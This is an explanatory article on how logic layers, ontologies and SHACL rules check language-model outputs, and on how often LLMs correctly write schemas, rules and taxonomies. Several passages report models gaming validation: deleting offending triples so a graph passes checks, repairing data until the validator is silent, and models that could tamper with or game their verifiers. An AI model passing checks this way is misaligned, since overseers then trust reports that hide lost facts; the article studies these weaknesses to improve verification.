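# When language models write the ontologies and rules that check them

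## How a logic layer checks a language model and what it guarantees

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next from patterns in its training data. It can get a company's rules wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. One remedy is a logic layer, a separate program that checks the model's answer or proposed action against rules written in a formal language, then passes it, blocks it or sends it back. Researchers call systems that combine a learned model with symbolic logic neurosymbolic.

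A *schema* declares the vocabulary of types, attributes, relations and variables that people or programs must use to state formal rules and cases. A *taxonomy* is a hierarchy of classes linked by "is a kind of". An *ontology* combines a schema and a taxonomy with logical statements from which a program can draw inferences. Each statement that the program takes as true is an *axiom*. The program that draws the inferences, or finds that the statements contradict each other, is a *reasoner* or *solver*.

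Specialists wrote ontologies and rules by hand for decades, but language models increasingly write them too, so a check on one model's output may depend on another model's work. It then matters whether a rule matches its *intent*, which is what the people responsible for the rule want it to allow and forbid in every case it covers. A formal rule is *faithful* if its result matches the intent in every case.

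### A leave policy, from prose to verdict

Suppose an employee handbook grants parental leave to full-time staff who have worked for the company for more than twelve months. Amazon's cloud division uses this rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* to explain a commercial service that tests chatbot answers against company documents. A language model first turns the handbook into a *policy model*, which consists of a schema and a set of logic rules. This kind of translation, from ordinary text into a formal language, is *autoformalization*. The schema here has three variables: `isFullTime` (true or false), `tenureMonths` (a whole number) and `eligibleForParentalLeave` (true or false). There is one rule:

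`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The notation puts each operator before the things it applies to, and `=>` means "if the first, then the second".

An employee tells a chatbot that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. A language model translates the exchange into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver then checks the claim against the rule. Both conditions hold, because she is full-time and 18 is greater than 12, so the claim follows and the verdict is VALID.

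If the employee instead has six months of service and the chatbot answers no, most readers of the handbook would agree with the chatbot, but the solver does not return VALID. The rule covers only employees who meet both conditions, so for anyone else the claim could be true or false. The answer "yes" gets the same verdict. To reject it, the policy model needs the converse rule, that anyone eligible must be full-time and have more than twelve months of service. The handbook leaves this second rule to common sense, so whoever formalizes the handbook has to notice that it is missing.

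### Entailment, consistency and soundness

The rules M and premises P *entail* the claim C (in symbols, M ∧ P ⊨ C) if C is true under every assignment of values to the variables that makes M and P true. A solver tests this by searching for a counterexample, which is an assignment that satisfies M, P and "not C" together. If there is none, the entailment holds.

A set of statements is *consistent* if at least one assignment makes them all true. An inconsistent set entails everything, because where no assignment satisfies the premises, no counterexample to any claim can exist. A checker therefore has to look for contradictions before it approves anything. The paper behind Amazon's service, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, orders the main verdicts accordingly. With the single rule above, they come out like this:

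| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | Premises: full-time, 18 months, not eligible |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Premises: full-time, 18 months. Claim: not eligible |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Premises: full-time, 18 months. Claim: eligible |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | Premises: full-time, 6 months. Claim: eligible |

A solver is logically *sound* if it reports an entailment only where one exists. Mathematicians can prove this property of the procedure once for all inputs. An and colleagues use the same word for a rate measured on test questions, calculated as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Their target is at least 99%, so a system could meet it and still wrongly approve one in every hundred answers it checks.

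### Open world and closed world

Verdicts also depend on how a program handles missing information. The *open-world assumption* treats unstated facts as unknown. If the employee says she has worked for 18 months but does not mention her hours, an open-world checker leaves `isFullTime` undecided and returns SATISFIABLE. The chatbot can then ask for her hours. The *closed-world assumption* treats unstated facts as false. A payroll program that does not find her name in its list of full-time staff classifies her as part-time.

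The same axiom can give different results under the open-world and closed-world assumptions. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) studies ontologies as checkers of AI agents that query knowledge graphs, which store facts in the form subject, relation, object. Suppose an axiom states that anything with a birth date is a person, and a record has a birth date but no stated type. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard language for such axioms, makes the open-world assumption, so an OWL reasoner infers that the record describes a person and finds no error. A closed-world checker flags the missing type as a violation. The two checkers agree that there is an error only when the record contradicts the axioms, for example when it also describes a city and another axiom states that no city is a person.

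So an axiom written to support inference can end up rejecting correct answers. Orzechowski and colleagues applied the closed-world reading and counted these false alarms. Experts curate the ontology of UniProt, a public protein database, but its flags on real agent answers were only marginally more precise than random flags.

### The guarantee and its four gaps

If M and P entail C, then C is true wherever M and P are true. A sound solver guarantees this for every approval, without exception. But the policy model M may still misstate the intended policy. If M contained the statement `eligibleForParentalLeave` without conditions, the solver would correctly conclude from M that a new part-time hire is eligible.

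Builders of these systems generally acknowledge the condition. *LeanGuard* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to control the tools an agent may call, and its guarantees are relative to the formal specification and to trusted inputs. *RAISE* (2026) trains models to write permissions in Cedar, Amazon's policy language. A solver proves that each policy satisfies a set of generated checks, and reviewers sample the results to judge whether those checks match the prose requirement. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give an example of a wrong program that meets its specification. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order.

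How often will a logic layer approve something that the intent forbids? Taking the user's own account of the facts as true, there are four possible sources of a wrong approval:

- **S**: the schema lacks a distinction that matters to the case. AWS gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim may come out VALID, although the service will probably list the phrase as untranslated.
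- **R**: the schema is adequate, but the rules differ from the intent. The handbook might exclude staff on probation in a later chapter that the policy model omits.
- **T**: the language model mistranslates the case, for instance by turning 18 weeks of service into `tenureMonths = 18`.
- **B**: the solver has a bug and reports an entailment that does not exist.

Suppose that none of these happens in a given case. Then the schema can express what matters, the rules decide the case as the intent does, the premises and claim represent it correctly, and the entailment is real. The approval must be right. Every wrong approval W therefore involves at least one of the four, and it follows that

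Pr(W) ≤ Pr(S) + Pr(R) + Pr(T) + Pr(B).

The sum is an upper bound and usually not an estimate, because faults can coincide, and some do no harm or cause a wrong refusal instead of a wrong approval. The bound holds even if the faults are not independent. With invented figures of 2%, 3%, 1% and 0.01%, the chance of a wrong approval is at most 6.01%. A perfect solver would lower that bound to 6%.

The mathematics removes only the solver's term. But a proof that the method is sound does not rule out a bug in the code, so An and colleagues have the solver return the rules behind each definite verdict for a separate theorem prover to recheck.

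For mistranslation the usual defence is repetition: several models translate the same text, and the system proceeds only if they agree. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, prove a limit on what this can achieve. Let β be the share of queries on which the translations tend towards the same mistake, each independently producing the same wrong answer with probability at least 1 − σ, where σ is below one half. If the system serves the majority answer of k translations, its rate of wrong answers is at least

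β(1 − e^(−2k(1/2 − σ)²)).

As k grows, this floor rises towards β. With σ = 0.1 and ten translations, it is already 96% of β. Voting filters out independent errors but not shared misreadings. In an experiment on ContractNLI, a benchmark of questions about contracts, 252 wrong answers from DeepSeek passed a two-vote agreement check. A further check against the source text withheld 63 of them, but also withheld 51 correct answers.

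Voting and rechecking the case do not affect S or R, because every translation uses the same schema and every verdict uses the same rules. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three conditions for a verifier: it must execute correctly, its acceptance conditions must fit the task, and the model under test must be unable to tamper with it. The first two overlap with the four sources above, but the sum leaves out tampering unless it is counted as a way of causing them.

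### Why people let a model write the rules

Formal structures are slow and expensive to build by hand, and the work requires people who know both the subject and the formal language. *LLM-Enhanced Semantic Data Integration of Electronic Component Qualifications in the Aerospace Domain* (2026) puts the set-up of one ontology-based system at about 60 person-days. The system cut the review of each component from 40 minutes to about five, which made the set-up worthwhile at scale.

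Language models can reduce the time and cost of building taxonomies and labelling data with ontology terms. *How Far Have LLMs Come Toward Automated SATD Taxonomy Construction?* (2025) concerns taxonomies of the comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts in their code. One earlier team had spent 57 person-hours on an initial taxonomy. The model-based tool sorted 448 comments in under two hours for 81 cents, though its categories did not always match the human ones well. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) covers the related job of labelling anatomical descriptions with terms from existing ontologies. In it, Balhoff and Lapp estimate that human work costs $7.41 to $54.35 per trait, assuming a wage of $100 an hour. The two best models cost about $0.26 and $0.43 per trait, and their quality was within the range of trained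 curators, though below that of the best curator.

People can review a model's draft and still get these savings. In *OntoExtend*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026) had models extend two working ontologies, one from the manufacturer Bosch, and ontology engineers judged that the drafts needed minor to moderate revision. Handwritten rules also have the problem of intent. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) point out that administrators struggle to verify that a policy permits exactly what they intend, whether a person or a model wrote it.

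Still, a fault in M can affect many answers, because developers create a policy model once and reuse it for every later check. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 leave questions, 2% of them from staff on probation, and the policy model omits the rule that excludes these staff. If the chatbot tells each of them that they qualify, and the translations are accurate, the checker approves 200 wrong answers. Asking again might expose a chance error, which affects only one answer, but here it produces the same verdict.

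Each of those approvals also comes with a proof. AWS advises customers to log the rules supporting a VALID result as "mathematically verifiable proof of validity", and an auditor who finds that record has less reason to look further than one who finds only a chatbot's assessment. Reusing M does have an advantage, because correcting a fault in it once corrects all later checks.

### The case for symbolic checking

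The solver is still needed. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a neural network's output can be certified correct only if a sound symbolic check stands between the network and its user. They note that accuracy is an average over many outputs, so even at 99.9% accuracy a user cannot know whether a particular output is correct. Accuracy can also drop on problems that differ from the training examples. SATNet, a neural network that learned Sudoku from examples, solved 98.3% of puzzles similar to its training set but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer given digits.

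Their design sends every candidate solution through a verifier and falls back on a symbolic solver if the candidate fails. Any solution the system returns satisfies the given constraints, whatever they are, because every solution must pass a sound check before it reaches the user. The neural network's reliability affects only the speed. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the benefit carries over to text. On 240 legal questions that required chains of two to four steps, handing the derivation to a solver raised accuracy from 87.9%, for the best purely neural method, to 98.8%.

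The Sudoku result, though, does not show that the same approach works for leave policies. Kong and colleagues limit their claim to domains where hard constraints exist and people can specify them, where checking a solution takes less computation than finding one, and where violations have serious consequences. Sudoku meets the first condition trivially because the puzzle's rules fully state what is intended, and anyone who formalized them wrongly would soon notice. For a company handbook, meeting that condition is most of the work. Kong and colleagues reply to enthusiasts of autoformalization that a translator feeding a sound solver still fits their design. They are right, because the output will satisfy the translated constraints, but their proposition assumes that those constraints are the right ones.

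The same question applies to "guaranteed safe AI", a 2024 proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that issues proof certificates. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) points out a gap in this approach if language models write the specification, because formal systems guarantee that a proof is valid but not that the translation into formal language is faithful.

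In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, calls neurosymbolic AI the only way to deliver the trust that customers need. Asked for the biggest challenges, he first names getting autoformalization right, then the difficulty groups of people have in agreeing on rules and what they mean. Amazon's own engineers had this difficulty when they tried to define the semantics of AWS's policies. Until people agree, there is no single intent for M to be faithful to.

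## Vocabulary: what a generated schema cannot express

A solver can use only the facts that the schema has variables for, so a company can decide exactly what a rule should require and still get wrong approvals. If parental leave depends on probation but no variable records probation, the rules cannot include that condition, and translating an employee's question drops any mention of it. Someone has to add the variable before the rules can be corrected.

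### How a model builds a schema

A model that builds a schema from documents has to find candidate terms, declare their types and relations, merge synonyms, and deal with whatever does not fit. *AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) ran such a process on more than 50 million documents without a predefined schema.

A small open model, Llama-3-8B, first processes each passage three times, to extract relations between entities, the entities that took part in each event, and relations between events. The first prompt specifies "all the important entities", so the model selects what counts as important before anyone has written a rule. The third allows only five relations between events: before, after, at the same time, because, and as a result. None of these can express "unless" in a handbook. If the program cannot parse the model's output, it records an empty list and continues.

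Bai and colleagues measured how much of a passage's information survives conversion to triples. A larger model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, and Llama-3-8B answered them. It scored 46.3% with no text, 65.1% with only the entity triples, 93.3% with the event triples added, and 99.3% with the full passage. Bai and colleagues say entity triples preserve about 70% of the content, but the model already gets 46% from guessing and memory. Measured from that baseline, the entity triples closed 35% of the gap to the full-passage score, and adding the event triples raised that to 89%. The 35% figure is probably more relevant to a logic layer, because an event in this system is a whole sentence, and a solver cannot compare the sentence "Sam has worked here for 18 months" with the number 12.

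Next the model names types by giving each entity, event and relation at least three short phrases. The prompt's sample answer for "Sam playing with his dog" includes "relaxing event", "bonding" and "friendship", which may help a search engine but are hard to use as conditions in a rule. For the relation "participated in", it lists both "attend" and "become part of", which a rule about union members would need to distinguish.

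A model can cause problems by merging too few terms or too many. AutoSchemaKG counts each distinct phrase as a concept, which produced 8.1 million concepts for Wikipedia. A rule written for "employee" would skip anyone the model had labelled only "worker". But if a model merges "employee" and "contractor" into "worker", no later rule can treat the two differently.

The paper's abstract reports 95% "semantic alignment" between these types and human ones. The paper measures this with BERTScore, which compares words by the similarity of their vectors in a language model. Words that occur in similar contexts, probably including "full-time" and "part-time", get similar vectors, so a schema could score well and still confuse two terms that a leave rule needs to distinguish.

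Systems differ most in how they handle content that the schema cannot express. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds graphs from reports on cyberattacks and keeps triples that fit no schema term, without forcing a type on them. Rules cannot refer to these triples, but a person can still find them. *OntoLogX* (2025) builds graphs from security logs and outputs an empty graph if the model cannot produce a valid one within the allowed attempts. This keeps invalid data out, but under a closed-world reading, anything missing from the graph counts as false, including an attack lost this way.

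A schema can also have the right term but define it in too little detail to express the rule. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translates a university's regulations into SHACL, a standard language for validation rules on graph data, in which each rule is a *shape*. One of its examples is the rule that all students must pay tuition fees before each semester. The resulting shape requires every student to have at least one value for the property `payFee`. It doesn't refer to semesters, so a student who has paid once will always satisfy it.

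### What a generated ontology leaves out

*HyDRA* (Kaiser, Leoveanu-Condrei and colleagues, 2025) uses machine-checked contracts throughout the process of generating an ontology. A language model first invents stakeholders for a subject, then adopts personas representing them to draft a description of the subject's scope and a list of competency questions, which the ontology must be able to answer. It then writes classes and properties in batches. After each batch, a program checks, among other things, that every class a property mentions exists, that no class is its own ancestor, and that every class except the root has exactly one parent. If any check fails, the model must revise the batch. The model is never given the documents that the ontology will later organise, because Kaiser and colleagues did not want the ontology to fit one small sample too closely.

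The test used 143 questions and answers about biomedical engineering from MedExQA, a medical benchmark. Three models each built two graphs from this material, one with an ontology generated by HyDRA and one with no ontology. GPT-4.1 then answered the questions from each graph alone.

| Model that built the graph | Accuracy with ontology | Accuracy without ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 95.1% |
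| o4-mini | 42.0% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 61.5% | 97.9% |

The source material contained every answer, but the runs with an ontology lost many of them, even though HyDRA accepts only ontologies that violate no contract.

Kaiser and colleagues blame the benchmark, because most of its questions need a single fact, and a graph without an ontology stores each fact almost as written. An ontology written without seeing the documents could cover all of these facts only if it were infinitely detailed, or if its competency questions happened to match the test questions. They expect ontologies to do better on questions that require several steps, and give three examples that database queries answered correctly but language models given the same graph as text did not. These examples are a good argument for querying a graph with a program, but they are not evidence that the ontology helps, because both methods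 used the graph built with it.

Models facing a long list of violations also sometimes deleted the offending triples instead of fixing them. The graph then passes validation with those facts missing. The accuracy figures don't show whether a missing fact had no place in the vocabulary or was one the model could have repaired but deleted.

Companies also give agents ontologies as background for their answers. In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) tested this on a commercial platform with ontologies that Tuan had developed. They ran 50 tasks from finance, insurance and healthcare on three models under four conditions, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 1,800 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4, the average score rose from 0.58 without the ontology to 0.77 with it. Plain paragraphs taken from the same ontology did at least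 as well, at 0.83.

The ontology made answers worse on some familiar terms. Scores on "combined ratio", an insurer's claims and expenses as a share of its premiums, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Scores on a question about payment-card security levels fell from 1.00 to 0.42, but that drop may be largely chance, because the same question scored 0.89 in a condition that used the same ontology and added only a judge that left the answers unchanged. The combined ratio scored 0.51 in that condition, so its fall looks real. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the supplied definitions crowd out what the model already knows.

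They also propose checking the agents' outputs, though they have not built the checker. Two of its tests would treat missing vocabulary in opposite ways. One requires the ontology to define every domain term in an answer, so a correct answer about probation fails if the ontology has no such concept. The other accepts an answer a whenever the ontology O does not entail its negation:

valid(a, O) ⟺ O ⊭ ¬a.

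With no concept of probation, O cannot contradict anything about it, and a wrong answer passes.

### Four faults in a small policy model

The effect of a vocabulary fault is easiest to trace with only a few variables. AWS describes four such faults in its account of the service's concepts and in its *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*.

| Fault | Example | Usual verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
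| Missing distinction | No variable records that a doctor's note is fake | VALID | Approves |
| Categories wrongly made exclusive | `customerType` is either `VETERAN` or `TEACHER`, and the customer is both | IMPOSSIBLE | Raises an alarm |
| Two variables for one concept | `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService` | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Abstains |
| Unit left unstated | "2 years" becomes `tenureMonths = 2` | SATISFIABLE | Abstains |

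If the service lists the fake note as untranslated, it also adds a finding named NO_TRANSLATIONS. But the overall result is the worst finding in a fixed order that runs from TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS to VALID. NO_TRANSLATIONS is not in that order, so an application that reads only the overall result would probably serve the answer.

The other three faults can also lead to a wrong answer being approved. Suppose a shop gives free shipping only to veterans, and the language model translates a customer who is both a teacher and a veteran as `TEACHER`. The variable can hold only one value, so the solver infers that she is not a veteran. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she must pay for shipping, the verdict is VALID. The remedy is to use a separate true-or-false variable for each status.

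HyDRA's contracts create a similar problem. An entity may move from its class to a subclass, but generally not to an unrelated class. If one document describes Maria as a veteran and the next describes her as a teacher, the second description counts as a violation unless one class is a subclass of the other. The model can resolve that violation by deleting the triple.

Duplicate variables can hide a contradiction between rules. In one of AWS's examples, one rule makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another excludes everyone in their first year. With a single variable for tenure, a full-time employee who has worked for six months triggers both rules, and the check returns IMPOSSIBLE, which alerts the company that something is wrong. But if the exclusion uses `monthsOfService` while every translation puts the six months into `tenureMonths`, the exclusion never applies and the solver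 approves the leave.

The missing unit causes wrong verdicts once the policy model includes the converse rule, that anyone eligible must have more than twelve months of service. If two years of service is translated as `tenureMonths = 2`, the solver rejects a correct "yes" to the employee and approves a wrong "no". Voting among translations misses the error if the models share it, and a rule that tenure cannot be negative also misses it, because 2 is a valid number of months. AWS's remedy is to write the conversion, "2 years = 24 months", into the variable's description. The solver does not use that description, so the verdict depends on whether the translating models follow it.

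### Invented terms and misused terms

A program can catch a nonexistent term by looking it up in the declared vocabulary. Kaewsawee and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found that only 49.6% of 351 formalized rules used property names from the university's ontology. The share rose to 86.6% after a program matched the names to a registry of permitted terms and synonyms. On 15 rules from the GDPR, the European data-protection law, for which they had picked the right properties by hand, exact matches rose from one to eleven. Showing the model the ten most similar names in the ontology, a more common technique, gave nine exact matches, and the difference between nine and eleven could be chance.

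Without a lookup, the harm from an invented property depends on the kind of rule. PolicyKG turns an obligation into a shape that requires at least one value for a property, and a prohibition into a shape that allows none. If the model invents the property in an obligation, no student has a value for it, so the report lists every student as a violator and someone will notice. If it invents the property in a prohibition, no student has a value for it, so every student complies. Such a rule is *vacuous*, meaning it passes every check without constraining anything. An invented class makes either kind of rule vacuous, because the shape then selects no records.

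A lookup cannot detect a real term used in the wrong place. PolicyKG's matching step may even introduce this error, since it falls back on approximate matching and could replace an invented name with a similar one that means something else. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of a query for "Who founded Dublin?" that uses the property `birthPlace` and so returns people born in Dublin. The query passes every check because its terms all exist and their types fit.

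They measured how often this happens by putting faults into correct queries on the UniProt protein database and testing three ontologies as checkers. Experts curated the first, a program derived the second from patterns in the data, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the third from a summary of the data with the names masked. The last column averages three drafts.

| Fault in the query | Curated | Derived from data | Written by Claude |
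|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 77.4% caught | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Term swapped for one of another type | 55.3% | 78.4% | 49.9% |
| Constant swapped for one of the same type | 3.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Changed meaning, such as minimum for maximum | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Invented identifiers are also the easiest errors to find without an ontology, because 80.5% of the queries containing them returned nothing when run. A checker that flagged queries at random, as often as the curated checker did, would have caught 45% of the changes of meaning. The ontology checks do not compare a query with the question behind it. A language model that read the question caught all 41 changes of meaning it judged. But acting on such a model's objections to agents' real answers spoiled more correct answers than it repaired wrong ones.

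Lookup raises false alarms when the declared vocabulary is incomplete. With UniProt's curated ontology, requiring every term to be declared was the largest source of false alarms. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that its own data use between 15,032 and 90,295 times each, so a strict lookup would reject correct queries that use them.

Better models invent fewer terms, but they still misuse real ones. In *NL2SHACL-Bench*, Zhou, Bobet and Acosta (2026) gave 234 descriptions of constraints, each with the ontology terms it needed, to four leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Nearly all the resulting shapes were valid SHACL, but on complex constraints the models often wrote a different rule from the one described. Some shapes left out the condition in a conditional requirement, so the requirement applied to every record.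 Others stopped partway along a chain of relations, so that a rule about the head of an employee's department, for example, would become a rule about the department.

### When the schema comes from the data it checks

Suppose a model reads a company's staff records, writes the patterns it finds into a schema, and then validates the records against that schema. If the schema permits every pattern in the records, they pass whether they are right or wrong:

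Pr(pass | records correct) = Pr(pass | records wrong) = 1.

A pass is equally likely whether or not the records are correct, so by Bayes' rule it does not change the odds that they are correct.

In practice, the check is rarely this circular. The data-derived ontology for UniProt permits a pattern only if it occurs at least five times, so it can flag a rare slip. This kind of check would still miss a systematic mistake, such as importing every contractor as an employee.

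Having a language model write the schema from a summary of the same data does little to make the schema independent of that data. In the drafts Claude wrote with names masked, the limits on which types a property may connect were all already in the data-derived ontology. Claude also added between 73 and 759 pairs of classes that must not overlap, but these flagged no answers that other checks had not already flagged. Of three further drafts written from a summary with the real names, two caught 7% and 9% of the agents' wrong answers, and the third caught 43% but also flagged 24% of the correct ones.

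Passing a check is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when the same ontology guided the agent. The curated check caught 14.3 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers when the agent had the curated ontology in its prompt than when it had the data-derived one. The data-derived check caught 4.8 points fewer when the agent had the data-derived ontology than when it had the curated one. Orzechowski and colleagues treat both results as exploratory. Part of the drop may come from the agent making fewer errors, since an agent that has read the ontology can avoid those the ontology would catch, which leaves a larger share that the check cannot catch.

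Tests of generated SHACL shapes have a similar weakness. Kaewsawee and colleagues acknowledge that their ontology, generated shapes and reference shapes all came from the same project. The generated shapes scored 100% on structure, which is guaranteed by the template that produced them. They scored 0.866 on behaviour, tested with example records for 69 of the 443 rules and measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Zhou and colleagues compare a generated shape with a reference shape on sample data that a program generates from the reference. If the reference finds no violations, a generated shape whose wrong target selects no records returns the same empty list and counts as equivalent. A theorem prover that compares the two shapes across all possible graphs exposed some of these false matches, but it ran out of time on many complex shapes.

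A clean validation report is also weak evidence when a model has edited the data to pass validation. In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), which catalogues machine-learned models of the forces between atoms, a language model repairs each graph until SHACL reports no new issue. People designed the SHACL shapes, but the report still covers only the errors they anticipated. Tuan and Sanyal derived their correct answers from the same ontologies they gave the agents, so any concept missing from an ontology was also missing from the answers.

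HyDRA comes closest to measuring circular validation directly, though it uses contracts instead of SHACL shapes. Language models wrote both the ontology and the graph, and the results passed the contracts even though many answers had been lost. The test revealed the loss because the 143 reference answers existed before the ontology.

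## Taxonomy: how often models misplace classes

A rule can apply to the wrong things even when the ontology has every term it needs. A rule about contractors covers agency drivers only if the taxonomy places "agency driver" under "contractor", directly or through classes in between. A rule about one class also applies to every class below it, so one wrong link can change the verdict for many classes even if every rule is written correctly.

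### How researchers score a hierarchy

Researchers call the automatic construction of ontologies *ontology learning*. LLMs4OL, a yearly competition, tests systems that use language models for it. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs4OL 2025 Overview*, describe three of its main tasks:

- *Term typing* assigns a term to a class: aspirin is a pharmaceutical drug.
- *Taxonomy discovery* takes a list of classes and finds the "is a kind of" links among them: a sedan is a kind of car.
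- *Non-taxonomic relation extraction* finds other relations between classes: aspirin treats headaches.

The organisers compare each system's answers with a *gold standard*, a reference made independently of the system, which here is an ontology already in use. In taxonomy discovery an answer is correct only if exactly that pair of child and parent appears in the gold standard. Three scores summarise the comparison:

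precision P = correct links / proposed links

recall R = correct links / links in the gold standard

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The winning 2025 entry for SWEET, an ontology of Earth and environmental science, had a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.50, according to results collected by Beliaeva and Rahmatullaev (2025), a competing team, in *Alexbek at LLMs4OL 2025 Tasks A, B, and C*. Of the 4,774 true links in the test, the entry found about 1,900 and missed about 2,900. It also proposed nearly 1,000 false ones.

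### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 teams could train on part of each of eight ontologies before predicting the remaining links. These were the best taxonomy scores:

| Ontology | Subject | True links in the test | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatOnto | Materials | 361 | 0.662 |
| Schema.org | Web pages | 311 | 0.657 |
| SWEET | Earth science | 4,774 | 0.500 |
| Plant Ontology | Plant anatomy and growth | 860 | 0.482 |
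| OBI | Biomedical studies | 3,536 | 0.397 |
| PROCO | Process chemistry | 563 | 0.387 |
| Disease Ontology | Human diseases | 12,396 | 0.181 |
| FoodOn | Food | 22,723 | 0.117 |

Term typing was easier than finding links. On OBI, the best F1 was 0.94 for typing and 0.40 for links. On a hidden ecology ontology with 16,273 links and no training data, the only team to enter scored 0.05.

The two largest ontologies have the lowest scores in the table, in large part because they have so many possible pairs of classes. *OntoLearner* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 26 ontologies, including the Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do. The Gene Ontology has 62,046 classes and 156,430 "is a kind of" links, but about 3.85 billion possible child-parent pairs. A model that wrongly accepted one false pair in a thousand would add about 3.85 million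 false links, so even if it found every true link, its precision would be about 0.04.

Qwen3-14B had the best score of any model on the Gene Ontology, 0.108, but it scored 0.784 on a small set of pairs that the researchers picked from that ontology. So it can often judge a single pair, but a full hierarchy gives it far more chances to be wrong. The highest taxonomy score in any subject was 0.421, for an ontology of products and offers.

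The 2026 competition replaced these tasks with broader ones, such as building an ontology from raw text or extending an incomplete one. Mishra, Meena and colleagues (2026), in *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse*, scored 0.593 on taxonomy links from raw text and 0.854 when the organisers supplied the permitted terms and part of the ontology. They used Qwen2.5-14B, an old open model, so these higher scores are probably due more to the tasks than to progress since 2025. In 2026 the system reads one document at a time and extracts the links it describes, whereas in 2025 it had to choose among all the classes of an ontology.

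For the extension task, Mishra and colleagues also filtered the output by vocabulary, keeping a link only if at least one of its two terms was already known. Like any vocabulary lookup, this filter accepts links that place a real class under the wrong real parent. The system scored zero on non-taxonomic relations in both tasks. Its prompt offered only six relations, such as "is-a" and "part of", so the model could not express "treats".

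Lisena, Plu and colleagues (2026), in *LettRAGraph at LLMs4OL 2026 task flagship*, found that stating taxonomy rules in the prompt improved results. They also kept only the links that two different prompts both produced, which can raise precision but loses any correct link that only one prompt found.

### What size, retrieval and training change

To isolate the effect of model size, Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026), in *When Does Bigger Help?*, gave 13 models the same prompts and the same *retriever*, a program that shortlists the ten most similar classes for each query. The best taxonomy scores were 0.42 on MFOEM, an ontology of emotions, 0.39 and 0.15 on two materials ontologies, and 0.36 on OBI. Converting the MFOEM results to counts shows what changes with size:

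| Model | Precision | Recall | Found per 100 true links | Invented per 100 true links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.62 | 62 | 1,215 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.09 | 0.61 | 61 | 637 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 0.15 | 0.59 | 59 | 326 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 55 | 108 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.49 | 49 | 90 |

Larger models reject more false links but do not find more true ones. The three smallest Qwen models had identical recall, probably because they accepted almost everything on the retriever's shortlist, so the shortlist alone determined their recall. GPT-5.5 was far more selective but still produced about two false links for each correct one.

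Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.5 had the highest taxonomy score on three of the four ontologies, ahead of all three GPT-5.6 models. Stronger models have since replaced every model in these tests and may do better, especially if they can inspect the whole hierarchy instead of judging shortlisted pairs.

In the OntoLearner paper's results, increasing model size improved taxonomy discovery much more on some ontologies than on others. From the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 14 billion, taxonomy F1 rose only from 0.02 to 0.11 on the Gene Ontology, but from 0.08 to 0.42 on the ontology of products and offers. The paper concludes that size helps term typing but not taxonomy discovery, a conclusion that fits the large biological and agricultural ontologies better than the others.

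Retrieval sets a limit that no later step can exceed. If the shortlist contains a share r of the true parents, recall cannot be higher than r, and even a model that judged every candidate perfectly would have

F1 ≤ 2r / (1 + r).

For the Gene Ontology, a shortlist of fifteen candidates contained 23% of the true parents, so F1 could not exceed 0.37. When Babaei Giglou and colleagues had a language model suggest likely parents and searched with those suggestions, the share rose to 31% and the maximum F1 to 0.47.

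Retrievers miss parents because they rank classes by how similar their names are in meaning. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether "car" is the parent of "sedan" or the reverse. True parent-child pairs in the Gene Ontology had similarities from 0.60 to 0.97, and many unlinked pairs scored above 0.8, so no cut-off separates the two groups.

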